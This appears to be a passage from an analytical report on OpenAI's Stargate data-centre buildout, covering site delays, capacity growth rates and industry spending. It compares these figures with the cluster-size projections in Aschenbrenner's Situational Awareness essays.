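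Cleanview argues that the strategy has not even saved time, because a grid-connected campus that Amazon began for Anthropic at about the same time passed 1 GW in March 2026, months before Abilene. The comparison covers only two sites and is weak evidence about projects that start now, since a developer joining the queue today could wait years for a grid connection.

In March 2026, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline that would fuel the Doña Ana County site, and environmental groups have asked federal regulators to allow more time for public comment. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, expects the delay to push the site into 2029. Work there continues, though. Epoch AI saw structural work in June, after Cleanview had found no buildings going up as of April. SemiAnalysis also warns against assuming that every data centre is late, and found that several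 of the ones CoreWeave uses were on time.

Local opposition is a growing risk. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and residents are resisting the Michigan site. In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign that backed curbs on data-centre construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures against AI infrastructure, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI promised to publish its construction plans in advance, stop asking local officials to sign broad secrecy agreements, and use less power when the grid is under strain. It also repeated an earlier promise to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need.

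In March 2026, OpenAI also cancelled a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took up the adjacent 900 MW with Crusoe. The cancellation came soon after the winter outages, but Epoch AI reports only that OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere.

### What "ahead of schedule" means

In April 2026, OpenAI said it was ahead of schedule on its target of securing 10 GW by 2029. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that the 10 GW consisted of signed contracts, and that Stargate had by then become a label for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans. That month, Abilene was the only Stargate campus in the United States with any capacity running, about 0.3 GW.

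*Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (OpenAI, 2025) had used the same phrase for 8 GW of "planned capacity". Even for contracts, the claim depends on which deadline is used. In September 2025 the Stargate partners promised to reach the 10 GW target by the end of that year, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI reached it about four months late, but well before the 2029 deadline.

OpenAI could still have 10 GW running by 2029. In its April survey, Epoch AI judged there was enough time to finish the seven sites by then, but expected financing and equipment to be hard to get at that scale.

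### The pace so far and the pace needed

OpenAI added 1.3 GW in 2025, or about 25 MW a week. Altman hopes to eventually reach a gigawatt a week, about 40 times that rate.

| | GW per year | MW per week |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2024 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Added in 2025 | 1.3 | 25 |
| Added in 2026, if OpenAI ends the year with 5–6 GW | 3.1–4.1 | 60–79 |
| Average needed in 2026–2030 to reach 30 GW | 5.6 | 108 |
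| A gigawatt a week | 52 | 1,000 |

OpenAI has to add an average of 5.6 GW a year, more than four times what it added in 2025, to get from 1.9 GW to 30 GW by the end of 2030. That requires growth of about 74% a year, much slower than the tripling of the previous two years. If OpenAI kept tripling its capacity each year, it would pass 30 GW in the middle of 2028. But tripling gets harder as the total grows. Going from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW took the equivalent of one large campus, while going from 10 GW to 30 GW in a year would take more than 15 campuses the size of Abilene.

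If OpenAI's capacity grew by a steady 74% a year, it would reach 3.3 GW at the end of 2026 and about 10 GW at the end of 2028. OpenAI would have to add nearly 13 GW in 2030, or about 245 MW a week. It could therefore reach 30 GW on time while building at about a quarter of Altman's weekly goal. At the same growth rate, it would not build a gigawatt a week until 2033.

If the 30 GW is facility power, OpenAI would need only about 21 GW of IT power, which means adding 3.8 GW a year, or growing by about 62% a year.

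If OpenAI reached 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, as the outside forecast expects, it would be well ahead of the steady path to 30 GW. It would have to add 3 to 4 GW during the year, and Abilene can supply only about 0.6 GW of that. Most of the rest would have to come from data centres where OpenAI rents capacity from Microsoft, CoreWeave and other cloud companies, and no public record shows how much of each building OpenAI uses.

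## How does the buildout compare with the projections in Situational Awareness?

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him and more than a year before Altman's pledges. He says he was fired because he asked outside experts for feedback on a safety research document, which OpenAI saw as leaking sensitive information, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. One chapter of the series, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, forecasts the size, cost and power needs of the largest AI computers up to 2030. The buildout has matched the figures for 2026, and total spending is ahead of them. The figures for 2028 look too high for any single site, especially on power.

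### A factor of ten every two years

AI companies train a model on a cluster, a large group of linked chips working on one job. Aschenbrenner started from the cluster behind OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. By public estimates, it had about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The newer H100 is two to three times as powerful, so he counted the cluster as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At about $25,000 per H100, with chips making up half the cost of a cluster, that comes to about $500 million.

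Situational Awareness extended the trend in the computing power that companies used for training, which had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold every two years.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
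| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

Aschenbrenner assumed 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling and networking, so his gigawatt figures cover the whole facility. He also assumed that a dollar would buy about 35% more computing each year. He called these estimates rough and said the trillion-dollar cluster could easily be about three times as powerful as the table shows. A site that differs from a row in the table by 20% or 30% is therefore weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy.

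### Several sites match the 2026 row

The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for the five largest at the end of November 2026.

| Site | Users | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1.48 million | 1,246 MW |
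| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 0.82 million | 1,037 MW |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 1.02 million | 824 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 0.77 million | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 0.77 million | 636 MW |

Abilene matches Aschenbrenner's 2026 projection almost exactly, with about 1 million H100-equivalents, 1.2 GW of facility power and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. About 760,000 of those H100-equivalents are in the six buildings that Oracle has confirmed.

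Amazon's New Carlisle site was the first to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts its IT power in March 2026 at 910 MW, or about 1.1 GW of facility power, and its cost by October at $39.3 billion. Colossus 2 was the first to pass 1 million H100-equivalents, in about June. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its cost at $35.8 billion in August, when the site was about three-quarters of its present size.

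The projection for 2024 was also accurate, since the leading sites had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in the middle of that year. But Aschenbrenner already had evidence of some of this buildout when he wrote. Amazon had bought a 1 GW campus next to a nuclear power plant, and there were rumours of a cluster of 1.4 million H100-equivalents in Kuwait.

Situational Awareness projected the size of training clusters, but a data centre is not always one cluster. Three companies share Colossus 2, and any large site may run many jobs at once, including answering users' questions. So although the sites have reached the projected size, the largest training runs may use only part of one.

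### No planned site matches the 2028 row

The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is a factor of nearly 11 every two years, slightly faster than Aschenbrenner's trend. At that rate, the record would reach 10 million H100-equivalents in mid-2028.

The sites now under construction are smaller than that. Epoch AI projects that the most powerful one, OpenAI's campus in New Mexico, will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents and a cost of $66.3 billion at the end of 2028. If no other site is more powerful by then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 14 months.

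The gap in power is much wider. The biggest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with about 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028. That is roughly 2.7 GW of facility power, about a quarter of the 10 GW Aschenbrenner projected. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error within that range would not close the gap.

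Much of the difference comes from better chips. The New Mexico site should need only about 0.43 kilowatts of facility power per H100-equivalent, less than half of what Aschenbrenner allowed. He had considered this possibility, and expected companies to use the same amount of power and get more computing from it. A 10 GW site as efficient as the one in New Mexico would have about 23 million H100-equivalents. Instead, companies are planning sites with less power than he forecast and about half the computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power at one site has doubled only every ten months, which is about a fivefold increase in two years.

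Power is also hard to get, as Aschenbrenner predicted. He called power probably the biggest constraint on supply and proposed natural gas as the solution. By his estimate, a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants, and the most efficient plants would take about two years to build. He blamed the remaining barriers on climate commitments and slow permits.

OpenAI's partners turned to gas, with 2.58 GW of engines planned for Shackelford County alone. But the wait for the most efficient turbines is up to seven years, and faster permits would not shorten it. Aschenbrenner said that building enough turbines would be harder than drilling the wells, but he underestimated how much harder.

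The 2028 projection could still come true. Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started, so a larger site could appear later. But it would have to be built far faster than Abilene was to reach 10 GW by the end of 2028.

### Counting several campuses as one

The result for 2028 depends on what counts as a cluster. Aschenbrenner noted that 10 GW would be much easier to find if companies could spread a training run over many places. Epoch AI normally treats buildings as one data centre only if they are less than about 10 km apart. The Abilene and Shackelford County sites are 20 km apart, so Epoch counts them separately.

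The table gives totals for different groups of OpenAI's planned sites. The group of four consists of three sites in Texas (Abilene, Shackelford County and Milam County) and one in New Mexico.

| What counts as one cluster | H100-equivalents | Facility power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's 2028 row | 10 million | 10 GW | Hundreds of billions |
| New Mexico alone | 5.1 million | 2.2 GW | $66 billion |
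| Abilene and Shackelford County | 4.6 million | 3.2 GW | $84 billion |
| Four sites in Texas and New Mexico | 12.2 million | 6.6 GW | $183 billion |
| All seven US Stargate sites in the April survey | About 18 million | Over 9 GW | – |

The four sites together would exceed the 2028 projection for computing and come fairly close to the one for cost. All seven sites would nearly match the 2028 projection for electric power, if they open on time.

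Companies already group distant sites in this way. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, is spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, each with several campuses. Epoch AI has worked out how a developer could spread a 10 GW training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts before they try this.

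But sites that share a name are not necessarily one training cluster. Most of Project Rainier's chips were running finished models, not training new ones. OpenAI will need much of Stargate for the same purpose, and Aschenbrenner forecast that kind of use separately. Adding up all of a company's campuses therefore makes his table look more accurate than it is. Counting Abilene and Shackelford County together is easier to defend, but together they reach less than half the computing and about a third of the power he projected for 2028.

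### Industry-wide spending is about a year ahead

Aschenbrenner assumed investment across the whole industry would double each year. He also gave the power needed as a share of US electricity production. The table converts those shares to gigawatts using his figure of 4,250 terawatt-hours a year.

| Year | World AI investment | AI chips shipped, in H100-equivalents | Share of US electricity | Average power |
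|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10 GW |
| 2026 | $500 billion | Tens of millions | 5% | 24 GW |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | About 100 million | 20% | 97 GW |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | Many hundreds of millions | 100% | 485 GW |

The power figures work out to 1 kilowatt per chip shipped that year, so they appear to describe new capacity rather than the total in use.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capital spending on AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year. That is about twice the Situational Awareness projection for 2026 and close to its projection for 2027.

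Company accounts are consistent with this. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI but exclude Oracle, SpaceX and the smaller cloud companies. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

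Epoch AI expected the total number of H100-equivalents sold, roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, to double or triple in 2026. That would add 20 to 40 million, in line with Aschenbrenner's "tens of millions". If the new chips need as much power as Abilene's, they would require roughly 24 to 47 GW of facility power, which puts his figure of 24 GW at the low end.

Satellite evidence suggests a lower figure for what is running. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 20.4 GW of facility power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it covered in September had about 44% of the world's AI computing. If the 99 sites have a similar share of the power, the world total is about 46 GW. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would have needed about 30 GW, and companies had not yet installed all of them, so the increase in 2026 would be at least 16 GW.

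AI revenue has grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner hoped. He extrapolated from OpenAI's early growth, when its revenue was doubling every six months, to suggest that a company like Google or Microsoft could have AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. OpenAI expected about $36 billion for all of 2026, and Anthropic was reportedly approaching an annual rate of $45 billion in May.

Investment would have to grow by about 68% a year to get from $1 trillion in 2026 to the $8 trillion projected for 2030, which is 7–8% of the world's current yearly output. The largest cloud companies have recently increased their investment by about 70% a year, but in June Epoch AI expected their capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They will increasingly have to borrow. Epoch AI sees no guarantee that rapid growth will continue after 2026.

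### Altman's goals beside the forecasts

Altman's commitment is small compared with Aschenbrenner's projections. OpenAI plans for 30 GW across the whole company in 2030, less than a third of the power Aschenbrenner projects for the largest single cluster that year. OpenAI's July forecast of $856 billion for 2026 to 2030 is about 6% of the $15.5 trillion that his doubling path implies for the world over the same period.

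The gap is smaller in computing capacity than in electric power. If OpenAI's 30 GW of data centers were on average as efficient as the New Mexico site, they would hold about 70 million H100-equivalents, compared with 100 million in the 2030 cluster Aschenbrenner projected.

But 30 GW is enormous compared with the industry in 2025. All the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of that year would need about that much power, which is also about the peak demand of New York State. The Decoder's lower figure for the world's AI chips, a little over 10 GW, appears to leave out servers, networking and cooling.

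Altman's goal of adding a gigawatt a week, or 52 GW a year, exceeds the growth that Situational Awareness projects for the largest cluster. The paper projects growth of 9 GW between 2026 and 2028, which OpenAI would add in nine weeks at Altman's rate. Projected growth from 10 GW in 2028 to 100 GW in 2030 averages 45 GW a year.

Altman's goal covers all of OpenAI's sites, so the industry-wide forecast is a fairer comparison. At a gigawatt a week, OpenAI alone would add more than twice the capacity that Aschenbrenner forecast for the whole world in 2026, and more than the high estimate of what the industry is adding this year. A year's additions at that pace would equal about half of his world total for 2028 and a ninth of his total for 2030. No company is near that pace now, but it would be ordinary for a leading company in 2030 if Aschenbrenner's industry forecast came true.
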